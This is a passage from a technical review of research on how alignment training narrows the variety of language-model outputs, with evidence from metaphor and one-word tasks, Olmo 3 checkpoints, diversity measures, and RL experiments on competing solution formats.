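In one full-scale training pipeline, the preferred answer may not have been there before alignment training. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 language models to pick any word, and 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity". The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave that word in 199 valid answers, but after SFT it was the model's most common answer, at 14 per cent. If the base model had given it 1.5 per cent of the time, 199 draws would have missed it only about one time in 20. SFT therefore probably made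 the word at least nine times as likely, although the base model might have given it in response to another prompt.

The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. In the examples that teach software tool use, an invented random-word tool returns it 21 times, more than any other word. Parikh calls this evidence correlational because he did not retrain the model without those examples. Two smaller models with intermediate checkpoints, OLMo 3 7B and Tulu 3 8B, never gave the word at any stage in 50 tries.

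### The dose for new facts

Researchers who teach models new facts have also found that repetition helps. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), ordinary fine-tuning on recent news made Llama 2 worse at answering questions about that news, but accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases added to the training data. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), which taught a Llama model facts about companies, the improvement began to level off at about three paraphrases per fact. The sandwich experiment repeated one sentence word for word, so a few different sandwich metaphors might have worked with fewer examples.

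Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied how far a single text affects answers on other subjects. They wrote 1,320 texts around 12 keywords, including one text that connects joy with the colour vermilion. They trained a model on one text at a time, then measured how much more likely the keyword had become after openings such as "The color of the sand typically is". After training on the vermilion text, the model described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

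The standard runs included the text in 20 to 40 consecutive training batches, but three presentations spaced 20 batches apart were enough to produce a measurable effect. The effect was largest for surprising keywords, those to which the model had assigned a probability below about one in 1,000 in their original context. This seems to contradict the metaphor results, in which the most surprising examples had the least effect.

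The two studies measured different things. Sun and colleagues divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before. A word that goes from one in a million to one in 10,000 has a ratio of 100, but would still rarely appear in 100 samples. River rose from 57 to 90 per cent, a ratio of only 1.6. Improbable answers can therefore have the largest relative gains and still be too rare for a user to notice.

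We can roughly compare the doses by multiplying the number of presentations by the text's share of each batch.

| Training | Presentations | Share of batch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One metaphor | 14 | 1/64 | 0.2 |
| Five to seven copies | 70 to 98 | 1/64 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Shortest effective run of Sun and colleagues | 3 | 1/8 | 0.4 |
| Their standard runs | 20 to 40 | 1/8 | 2.5 to 5 |

The learning rates and models also differed, so only large gaps in the last column are informative. But the amount of training used to teach the sandwich metaphor was not unusual for this kind of research. *FineTuneBench* (2024), a test of commercial fine-tuning services, trained models on new facts for up to 30 passes, with one example per batch. It used at most 20 passes to change facts the models already knew, because performance on those levelled off sooner.

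### Asking the base model

If the favourites come from pretraining, a suitable prompt should bring them out without any fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues tried three prompts on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. The first was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", with the topic varied. The second added three familiar metaphors, such as life as a journey, before this basic prompt. The third added "Sure! Happy to help." before it, to sound like an assistant.

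Answers were varied and often untidy after the basic prompt, and most uniform after the assistant prompt. The table shows each base model's favourite answer after the assistant prompt, next to that of the Llama model fine-tuned only on the form.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 base | Olmo 3 base | Qwen3 base | Llama 3.1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) | river |
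| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) | photograph |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) | shadow |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) | map |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) | compass |

These results show that base models can have strong preferences, and that a few words containing no metaphor are enough to reveal them. But time is an unusually favourable example. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent assistants for metaphors on 12 topics, each model's answers varied least, on average, when the topic was time. On the other four topics here, the favourites' shares range from 16 to 56 per cent.

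The favourites also change too much for the base model alone to determine them. In Llama, fine-tuning on the form changed three of the five, and some changed again in Meta's own assistant. Olmo 3's base model compared time to a thief in 85 per cent of its answers, but the sample answers printed for its SFT, DPO and RL versions all say that time is a river. Those samples are only one answer per stage, to a slightly different request, but in the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained from 43 other open models, 90 per cent used a river and 4.5 per cent a thief. If Olmo 3 is like those models, its alignment training replaced a strong favourite with another answer that the base model could presumably also produce.

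Changing the examples in the prompt had a similar effect. With three well-known metaphors as examples, time was a river in 82 per cent of answers and a thief in 17 per cent. With three less conventional ones, the shares fell to 27 and 2 per cent, and the remaining answers compared time to 26 other things. Examples about nature led to more mist, seeds and gardens. Fortier and colleagues therefore suggest that a base model has several sets of associations, and that the prompt or the SFT data determine which one appears.

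A further experiment could test whether a base model's preferences predict what it learns most easily by adding the same thief metaphor to the fine-tuning data of Llama and Olmo 3. Thief ranked only sixth among Llama's preferred metaphors, so if the base model's preferences determine how strongly a new example affects it, Olmo 3 should adopt the metaphor much more readily.

### An independent check with one-word answers

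Parikh found more direct evidence that preferences come before SFT. He asked the 105 models for any word, and for one-word examples in 95 categories, such as trees and tools. For each request, he took the most popular answers, about six on average, and compared the probabilities that four base models gave them. The base models ranked the most popular answer first for 56 to 68 per cent of requests, against about 17 per cent by chance.

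For OLMo 3.1 32B the figure was 68 per cent both before and after SFT, but the favourite's share of the candidates' probability rose from 44 to 58 per cent. We would expect both results if SFT mostly sharpened an existing ranking. The test also avoids the main weakness of the search for seed distributions, because Parikh did not search through many prompts for the closest match. However, the base model ranked another answer first in at least 32 per cent of cases.

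Word frequency in ordinary text does not explain these preferences well. Fortier and colleagues mention a preliminary finding that frequency in the pretraining corpus could not predict the metaphors, but they give no figures. Parikh used a general word-frequency list and found that the most popular answer was the most frequent candidate word in only 14 of 96 cases. For example, "potato" is more common than "carrot", but it made up only four of 828 answers to a request for a vegetable. If the models had chosen answers in proportion to their frequency, their favourite would have had an average share of 12 per cent instead of 63 per cent.

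Word counts are the wrong measure of pretraining's influence, so these figures do not show that pretraining is unimportant. A better measure would be how often people write "carrot" when they need an example of a vegetable. Surveys of people can partly substitute for this. In older surveys, mostly of American students, 31 per cent of people named "oak" as their first tree, whereas it made up 95 per cent of the models' answers. In the 14 categories with full survey results, the models shared people's favourite in only five, although 92 per cent of the models' favourites were answers that somebody in the surveys had given.

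### Whether the base models learned from chatbots

The preferences may instead come from other models' alignment training, through the chatbot text now on the web. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran a detector of AI-written text on two large web collections used for pretraining. Its estimates were flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then rose sharply, as did the frequency of phrases such as "as a large language model".

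All three base models in the metaphor experiment are recent enough for this to matter. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) gives 2023 as the end date of Llama 3.1's training text, and Olmo 3's midtraining data include instructions with answers. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar of Qwen3, because it needed less prompting to converge. The same concern appears in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), which compares OpenAI's base model davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic tests contaminated the air.

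The assistant prompt makes the problem worse. A model that had read many chatbot conversations would have learned what usually follows "Sure! Happy to help.", including the metaphors. Fortier and colleagues would still be right that the preferences were in the base model before its own alignment training, but their further suggestion that convergence may arise naturally from the objectives of language-model training would be much harder to support.

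The closest test so far concerns what models write about themselves. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) compared a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, whose training text predates modern chatbots, with OLMo 2 1B. She found that the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in Pythia's 383 billion training tokens. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining data, and about 2,664 times per billion in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data.

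The OLMo 2 base model mostly did not pick up the habit of denying feelings from the web, although Šekrst had expected it to. After "As an AI language model, I don't have", the base model gave "feelings" a probability of 0.1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. This is evidence against the idea that a little chatbot text in pretraining gives a model a chatbot's default answers.

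It is weaker evidence about what a prompt can bring out. The OLMo 2 base model sometimes wrote in the first person as an AI, and 74 per cent of those cases came when the prompt began a story about a chatbot. Pythia produced 62 apparent cases in 42,500 continuations, but on inspection none was real. Chatbot text may therefore have given OLMo 2 a pattern that appears only with a suitable prompt, and the same could be true of the metaphors. But both models are small, and a stock phrase about being an AI is less likely than a river metaphor to appear in text written by people.

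Schaeffer and colleagues trace the comparison of time to a river back to Heraclitus and point out that a strong preference for it could simply reflect how people write. They tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that chatbots had written most of them. Chatbot text can hardly explain the earliest cases of convergence, since text-davinci-002 was already settling on 97 before ChatGPT existed. But the base model davinci did not favour 97, so that case does not support the selection view either.

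The cleanest test would repeat the metaphor experiment on a model that has never read chatbot text. Suitable models exist, but nobody seems to have published such a test. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* is a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931. Its modern twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of training computation. If both base models compared time to a river or a thief after the assistant prompt, chatbot text would not be needed to explain the preference. If only the modern twin did, chatbot text would be a plausible explanation, as would other text written since 1930.

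The chat version would be less useful for this, because its developers trained it with a modern language model as judge. *A Language Model from 1913* describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text up to 1913, and a version of it fine-tuned on LIMA, the dataset used in the metaphor experiments. But that fine-tuning made the model much worse at predicting text from its own period, so its answers might reflect the damage more than its original preferences.

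Comparing models trained on text from different years would separate the effect of chatbot text from that of other changes in the language. Thomas and colleagues trained small models of 411 million parameters, each on web text from a single year between 2013 and 2025. If chatbot text causes the convergence, models like these should start to give more uniform metaphors when their training text comes from after 2022, and the change should be much larger than the usual difference between consecutive years.

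## Where in training variety is lost, and how far the training data decide it

A base model may already prefer rivers and oaks, but it also gives many other answers, and those become rare at some stage of training. On the selection view, most of this loss of variety should occur during SFT, because later stages mainly sharpen the behaviours selected there. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss through the Olmo 3 family, whose developers published checkpoints from three lines of training that start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

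### Three lines of training

The Think line produces models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million reasoning traces with answers, all from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The models then go through DPO and RL with automatic checks. The Instruct models go through the same three stages but answer directly. Their 2.2 million SFT examples contain no reasoning traces, include calls to software tools and come from more sources, including several versions of GPT. For the RL-Zero line, the developers skipped SFT and DPO and applied RL directly to the base model. They produced six versions with different rewards or lengths of training.

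Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, from school maths and programming to stories and contested questions about values. Their main measure, semantic diversity, is the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
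| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The Think line loses its variety at the stage of training the selection view predicts, but in the Instruct line DPO accounts for about a third of the loss. On two sets of news summaries, DPO reduced variety by 53 and 44 points, more than SFT had.

A related measure, the Vendi score, converts the similarities into an equivalent number of completely different answers. On average it fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the two finished assistants. For stories it fell from 6.9 to 2.6, although a language model used as a judge rated the assistants' stories better than the base model's in 97 per cent of cases.

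The 93 per cent for RL-Zero is less impressive than it looks because most of these models also stayed close to the base model in ability. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. One version was trained for longer on code, and its first-attempt score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, rose from 1.6 to 66.5 per cent. Its answers as a whole stayed as varied as the base model's, but its correct programs scored only 0.071 for diversity, below the finished Instruct model's 0.091, which means that much of the variety it kept was in its incorrect answers.

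### Variety that came back

The developers started the Instruct line from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That Think model had already lost 62 per cent of its diversity. After a second round of SFT, on the Instruct data, the loss was only 38 per cent. For the median task, 40 per cent of the lost diversity returned.

The published scores show that recovery varied widely between tasks. The second round restored 79 to 89 per cent of the lost diversity on two sets of maths problems, a test of predicting a program's output and a set of questions about common misconceptions. It restored 12 per cent for stories and 1 per cent for HumanEval, and diversity fell further on two other tasks. The second round therefore helped least with most of the open-ended requests, where users would most want variety.

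Some of the recovered variety came from worse answers. For instance, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92 to 73 per cent in the second round. But correct answers also became more varied. Among these, about half the lost diversity returned on GSM8K and about nine tenths on the two harder sets of maths problems.

This fits poorly with the selection view, at least in its crystal form. Training after the crystal has formed should keep its general form, but here more SFT partly undid the order that the first round had produced. SFT also had very different effects with different data. Samanta and colleagues could reply that their settling phase covers only DPO and RL, and that broader data selected a broader distribution that the base model also had. These measurements can't rule that out, because they record how varied the answers are, not which answers the model gives. But even if that reply is right,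 the training data decide how much variety survives SFT.

It is unclear which feature of the data mattered. Karouzos and colleagues blame the use of only two teachers and advise developers to use more. But the two SFT sets also differ in subject matter, tool use and the presence of reasoning, and no run changed only one of these. Nobody trained the base model on the Instruct data alone, so the result may depend on training on narrow data first and broad data second. The DPO preference pairs also differed.

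Both lines also ended with about the same diversity, 38 and 34 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data determine when variety disappears but not how much remains. But the two lines share a first round of SFT and an RL method, so they are weak evidence that diversity generally falls to the same level whatever the data.

They also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the collapse in variety, by giving the Think models an empty reasoning block so that they answered at once. They concluded that this never restored variety and that the collapse is therefore in the weights. Their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. Diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 on one set of news articles, against the base model's 0.279. However, the summaries also got much worse. Without reasoning, the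 share of the model's news summaries that the judge preferred to the reference summaries fell from 98 to 50 per cent.

### Fewer mistakes, or fewer good answers

A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers, and that loss of variety is not a problem. To separate it from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues calculated diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 answers and once for only the correct ones. If training had only removed mistakes, the second score would not have changed. Dividing the fall in the second score by the fall in the first gives a rough estimate of how much of the lost diversity is real narrowing. The table gives this share for the finished Instruct model.

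| Task | All answers, base → tuned | Correct answers, base → tuned | Share that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (obeying rules about form) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
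| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text gives somewhat different shares: 83 per cent for IFEval, 57 to 64 for maths, 38 for MBPP and under 10 for HumanEval. The MBPP figure looks like a slip, since 38 per cent is the share due to removing mistakes when calculated from these scores.

The two extreme rows, IFEval and HumanEval, are easy to misread. IFEval checks only the form of an answer, such as its length, so an answer can pass with almost any content, and removing failed answers hardly affects variety. On HumanEval, the base model solved only 14 per cent of the problems in at least one of 16 attempts, so its score for correct answers comes from at most 23 problems. It did far better on MBPP, which suggests it often failed HumanEval because of the expected answer format.

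Losing variety among correct answers makes voting less useful. Voting, a common way to improve accuracy, takes the most frequent of many sampled answers, and it helps only if the samples contain different mistakes. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points. The Think model was still much more accurate.

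Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, instead attribute most of the apparent loss of variety to each answer covering more views. They asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its chat version 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. The base model's answers averaged 37 words and mostly took one side. The chat model's averaged 412 words, usually presented both sides, and differed much less from one sample to the next. Five samples from the base model might contain three yeses and two noes, while five from the chat model might all be much the same balanced essay.

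Lake and colleagues compared the two models' answers to 50 open questions from the LIMA dataset to see whether the chat model had lost anything useful. GPT-4 rated how much of each base answer the chat answer covered and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with a lot of uncovered material tended to be unhelpful. This is reasonable evidence that the chat model left out little of value, although GPT-4 is also a tuned assistant, so its ratings may be biased towards the kind of answer the chat model gives.

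Merging can't explain the loss of variety when the user wants a single item, such as a random number or the main setting of a story. It can only explain the loss where one answer has room for several items, such as three arguments about Noah's ark.

### When unpredictability is the goal

Games against an opponent who can see the model's probabilities provide a cleaner test, because random play is the best strategy and any loss of variety makes the model play worse. West and Potts used hide and seek as well as the rock paper scissors described earlier. In hide and seek, the model chooses one of several hiding places, and the opponent searches the one the model is most likely to choose. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the stages of its Tulu 3 training.

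| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| After SFT | −21 | 6 |
| After DPO | −34 | −30 |
| After RL | −34 | −34 |

Neither removing mistakes nor merging information can explain this decline. Its timing also resembles that in Olmo 3's Instruct line more than in its Think line. The model lost about twice as many points during DPO as during SFT in rock paper scissors, and almost as many during DPO as during SFT in hide and seek. RL changed little.

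The poetry contest may help explain why preference training has this effect. Crowd workers made 720 comparisons between poems, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. Overall preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Training on such preferences would reward pleasantness but not originality. The contest covered only four topics, though, with five poems per model on each.

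### One token at a time

Yang and colleagues measured the loss of variety using what they call the branching factor, the effective number of choices for each token. Over whole answers, it was two to five times lower in tuned models than in their base models. At the start of an answer, it could be about 12 in the base model and 1.2 in the tuned model. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 likely openings (12⁵) and the tuned model two or three (1.2⁵).

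The branching factor also tends to fall as a model writes, with or without alignment training. When Yang and colleagues replaced the start of an answer with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again, in both base and tuned models. A model's own earlier text therefore narrows what comes next, and alignment training makes the range of continuations narrow from the start. This fits their nudging test, in which a few words from a tuned model narrowed a base model's later choices. But the branching factor measures variety of wording, so it doesn't show how much variety of meaning is lost.

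In these measurements, the stage that reduced variety most differed between models. For stories, SFT lowered the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42 per cent and DPO lowered it by 20 per cent, but for the 13B version the figures were 15 and 26 per cent. In another group's training pipeline, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or a standard RL method then lowered it to 2.17. This second drop was smaller with a version of DPO that repeatedly collected new answers from the current model.

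Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, found that variety in OLMo 2 7B fell at every stage, including RL. They gave a separate base model ten answers to the same prompt, one after another, and measured how hard the last one was to predict. If the answers are all alike, the last one should be easy to predict. To stop random noise from counting as variety, they multiplied the result by a measure of how plausible each answer was by itself.

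### Measures, temperatures and prompts

Studies disagree partly because they measure diversity differently. Karouzos and colleagues found that the diversity of stories, measured by distinct runs of words, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the distance between the stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Think's stories were more varied in wording than the base model's but more similar in content. The base model may also score low on wording because it repeats itself within a story.

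On contested questions of value, the distance between Think's answers fell by 78 per cent, but the score from a classifier that detects contradictions between answers barely changed, from 1.09 for the base model to 1.04 for Think. A score above 1 means that the answers contradict each other more than they agree. Karouzos and colleagues admit that contradictions may reflect either a range of opinions or incoherence.

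Even for random numbers, the choice of measure can reverse the result. West and Potts also asked models for sequences of ten numbers between 0 and 10. The finished 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model used the numbers more evenly overall than its base model did, but only because it avoided repeats. A truly random sequence of this kind most often has three repeats, as the base model's did, while the tuned models' sequences most often had none.

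The measure that Khoriaty and colleagues propose has a different weakness. In a test on invented texts, it scored scrambled answers built from several templates at 0.29 and coherent answers of several kinds at 0.19, though the coherent answers should have scored higher. It may therefore count some of a base model's nonsense as variety.

Sampling temperature also matters. Khoriaty and colleagues, like West and Potts, sampled at 1.0 from the full distribution, whereas Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6 from only the most likely tokens, those making up 95 per cent of the probability. A temperature of 0.6 raises every token's probability to the power 1/0.6 before rescaling, so a token ten times as likely as another becomes about 46 times as likely. Karouzos and colleagues checked the base model at 1.0 and found that using 0.6 had lowered its diversity by only 11 per cent. But for this check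 they also tightened the cutoff from 95 to 70 per cent, which reduces variety and so hides part of the effect of temperature. They did not repeat the check for the tuned models.

At low temperatures, the gap in variety between base and tuned models can nearly disappear. Yang and colleagues sampled answers to science questions at a temperature of 0.6, with five worked examples in the prompt, and found branching factors of 1.31 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model and 1.28 for the tuned version. The two- to fivefold differences they reported came from sampling at 1.0, mostly on other tasks.

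Raising the temperature of a tuned model does not reverse the loss of variety. For each tuned 8-billion-parameter model, West and Potts looked for a temperature, up to 3.0, that made the next token at least as unpredictable as in the base model. The tuned models' random numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the added randomness produced invalid answers.

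How much a base model's answers vary before alignment training depends partly on the prompt. A bare question leaves open what kind of text should follow, and some of the variety disappears once the prompt makes clear that the text is an assistant's reply. Lake and colleagues measured this by giving the Llama 2 base model a prompt designed by Lin and colleagues. They calculated the similarity of two answers as the share of distinct words the answers had in common.

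| Questions | Base, bare question | Base, with sample answers | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed yes-or-no questions | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Open questions | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The prompt alone produced about a third of the increase in similarity on the disputed questions and more than half on the open ones. The answers also became much longer, and long texts tend to share more common words, so length may explain part of the increase. Even so, studies that give the base model a bare question probably overstate how much variety training removes.

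### Fine-tuning towards a more varied target

If SFT reduces variety because its examples are narrow, then varied examples should restore it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this by comparing how often two answers from a model coincide with how often two people's answers do. If *p*(*y*) is the share of people who give answer *y*, and *q*(*y*) is the model's probability of giving it, the ratio is

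*R* = Σ *q*(*y*)² ÷ Σ *p*(*y*)²

If people split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over three answers, two people chosen at random give the same answer 38 per cent of the time. Two answers from a model that splits 80, 15 and 5 per cent match 66.5 per cent of the time, so *R*, the ratio of the two rates, is 1.75. The model's answers have too little variety when *R* is above 1 and too much when it is below 1.

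The experiment used four already tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10 per cent of the human level on all three surveys. In a second experiment, with human-written programs, two models started out too uniform and two too varied, and fine-tuning moved all four closer to the human level.

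The paper also proves that the model's and people's chances of a repeat differ by at most √KL(*p* ‖ *q*). For instance, if fine-tuning brings the divergence down to 0.0025, the two chances differ by at most 0.05. Since the SFT loss is lowest when this divergence is zero, enough varied data and successful training must produce roughly the right variety.

Training on a small dataset can reduce variety at first. One model began close to the human level on an American survey, and a few examples pushed its ratio to 2.22 before more data brought it back. If people split evenly on a question, two small samples might produce models that split 80 to 20 in opposite directions. The average of the two models matches the even split, but two answers from the same model agree 68 per cent of the time instead of 50.

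Surveys are an unusually favourable case because many people answer the same question. Instruction datasets usually give one answer per prompt, so a model must infer from other prompts how varied its answers should be. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that training on more SFT examples of this typical kind made stories less varied. They measured variety as the entropy of labels for story features such as setting and genre. Among Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after tuning, the larger models generally wrote less varied stories than the smaller ones.

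In both studies, SFT moved the model towards the variety of its examples, though the studies seem to disagree about what more data does. The survey data were more varied than most of the models, while the instruction data were less varied than the base models. Springer and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the length and settings of training, with models that fitted the instruction data better producing less varied stories.

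One remedy for the loss of variety separates choosing what to write about from writing it. During pretraining, each document follows a short list of tags, such as its topic and the people in it, so the model learns to produce varied tags and then matching text. The examples used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also have tags, but SFT trains the model only to produce the answer, not the tags. When a user makes a request, the model writes its own tags, then an answer that follows them.

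On stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85 per cent of the gap in variety between ordinary SFT and the base model. Springer and colleagues also found more variety than with ordinary SFT on three other sets of prompts and at every model size they tried. SFT still changes weights that the tags depend on, so the method doesn't guarantee that the model will choose tags as it did before SFT. But the result is strong evidence that a model can learn to answer like an assistant and keep most of the variety it had after pretraining, provided its developers add the tags before pretraining.

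## Which of several pretrained patterns wins

If alignment training settles on one of several patterns learned in pretraining, released models provide little evidence about what determines which one, because researchers cannot vary those models' pretraining data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on data mixtures they chose, and then applied RL.

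### Three ways to write a solution

Each mixture contained general mathematical text and one or more collections of solved problems. Each collection had a format that software could recognise.

| Format | Collection | Solutions | Model that wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Python function | TinyGSM | 12.3 million | GPT-3.5 |
| Code between special tags | OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Mixtral 8x7B |
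| Ordinary prose | OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Llama 3.1 405B |

All three patterns were in the models before any RL, but they came from other companies' models. There was no SFT stage, and the RL used GSM8K's training questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. On the test questions, Zhao and colleagues tracked how often the model used each format and how often its answers in that format were right.

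In the small model pretrained on all three collections, functions became the dominant form of answer within the first pass through the training questions. Overall accuracy rose most during the same period, but pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training.

Another small model was pretrained on one pass of TinyGSM and four passes of the tagged-code collection. It initially wrote 62 per cent of its answers in tagged code and 28 per cent as functions, but functions, which were more accurate, became dominant. When the researchers doubled the tagged code to eight passes, the starting shares were similar and functions were still more accurate, but tagged code became dominant and accuracy fell.

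By contrast, the larger model wrote prose least often and was most accurate with functions after pretraining on all three collections, but RL then made prose its main format.

| Model | Collections in pretraining | Most accurate format before RL | Main format after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | All three | Function | Function |
| 150M | TinyGSM, tagged code four times | Function | Function |
| 150M | TinyGSM, tagged code eight times | Function | Tagged code |
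| 1B | All three | Function | Prose |
| 1B | TinyGSM and prose | Function | Prose |

The data alone do not determine which pattern wins, since models of different sizes pretrained on the same mixture converged on different formats. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better able to solve problems in prose, while the smaller one relied on simpler code.

A larger KL penalty made the takeover less complete. With the penalty at 0.01 instead of 0.001, the small model trained on all three collections kept writing some of its answers in prose. Its accuracy on a single attempt was about the same, and its pass@64 no longer fell. Removing the penalty gave much the same result as setting it to 0.001. These runs used PPO, a standard RL method, but with GRPO, functions took over even at 0.01.

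### What starting share and accuracy predict

The prediction from the ratio formula for RL with a KL penalty depends on whether the model can learn to avoid wrong answers within a format. If it can, the ideal result at a low penalty is the starting model with its wrong answers removed. On any given question, each format's share is then proportional to its starting share multiplied by its accuracy. Functions starting at 28 per cent, against 62 per cent for tagged code, would need to be 2.2 times as accurate to reach an equal share, and neither format would take over.

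If accuracy within each format stays fixed, the model can increase its reward only by changing formats, so a format's accuracy acts as that format's reward in the formula. At *β* = 0.001, a lead of one percentage point in accuracy multiplies the more accurate format's odds by about 22,000, so that format should win almost regardless of how common it was at the start. At *β* = 0.01, the same lead multiplies the odds by only 2.7. This version better explains the rapid takeovers, and also why some prose survived a stronger penalty, provided the formats' accuracies were within a few points of each other.

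Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs*, analyse a similar simplified model, which picks a reasoning method and then answers. They prove that RL can converge on the method with the highest success rate. In experiments on number puzzles, long sums and hard maths problems, they sorted answers by method, then measured each method's success rate by giving the model the start of an answer that used it and having the model complete it. After RL, the models used the more successful methods more often. In one number puzzle, each method's success rate hardly changed, so nearly all the improvement came from choosing better methods.

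Three of the five rows in the table above contradict this prediction. Zhao and colleagues call the run with eight passes of tagged code a failure of RL, but they measured accuracy on test questions, while RL rewarded answers to training questions. The tagged-code solutions came from the training questions of GSM8K and MATH, so after eight passes the model may have remembered many of those answers in that format. Tagged code could then have earned more reward in training despite its lower accuracy on the test. TinyGSM was also derived from GSM8K's training questions, but the model read it only once. Measuring each format's accuracy on the training questions before RL would show whether the prediction really failed.

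The larger model's choice of prose is harder to explain in this way. Its prose may have improved faster than its code once RL began, in which case accuracy at the start is the wrong thing to measure. Or the comparison may have been unfair, because the model chose which format to use for each question. If it wrote functions mainly for easy questions, functions would look more accurate than they were. Starting each answer for the model, as Chen and colleagues did, would allow the two formats to be compared on the same questions.

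The way RL uses its samples also affects the result. Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, in which they collected the model's correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the new model's answers. The mix of formats shifted only mildly over three rounds. This is roughly what we would expect, because supervised fine-tuning reproduces the mix of formats in its data. If one format were consistently 1.5 times as accurate as another, each round would multiply its odds relative to the other by about 1.5, for a total of about 3.4 times over three rounds.

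A pattern's starting share matters most when it is very low. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2 7B, which started at a probability of about 3.5 per cent, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the quotation. Qwen3 1.7B started at about 0.5 per cent and never learned it. The models differ in other ways, but changing the starting probability by fine-tuning had the same effect. Accuracy can therefore decide between two formats only if the model uses both often enough for RL to reward them.

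### Agreement between companies' models

Zhao and colleagues controlled their models' training data, but companies choose their data separately and their models still give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* measured this similarity on 100 requests from real chats, which Fortier and colleagues later reused. The researchers tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, taking 50 answers to each request at a temperature of 1.0. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the most similar pair was DeepSeek-V3 and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

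For each request, the researchers also took the 50 most similar answers from all 25 models and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if every model's answers were completely distinct, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if different models' answers were indistinguishable. The average is therefore closer to the value for distinct models.

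The similarity scores exaggerate the agreement here too. By one count, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers that express different ideas score above 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request score that high two to three times as often, so some agreement remains after allowing for the exaggeration.

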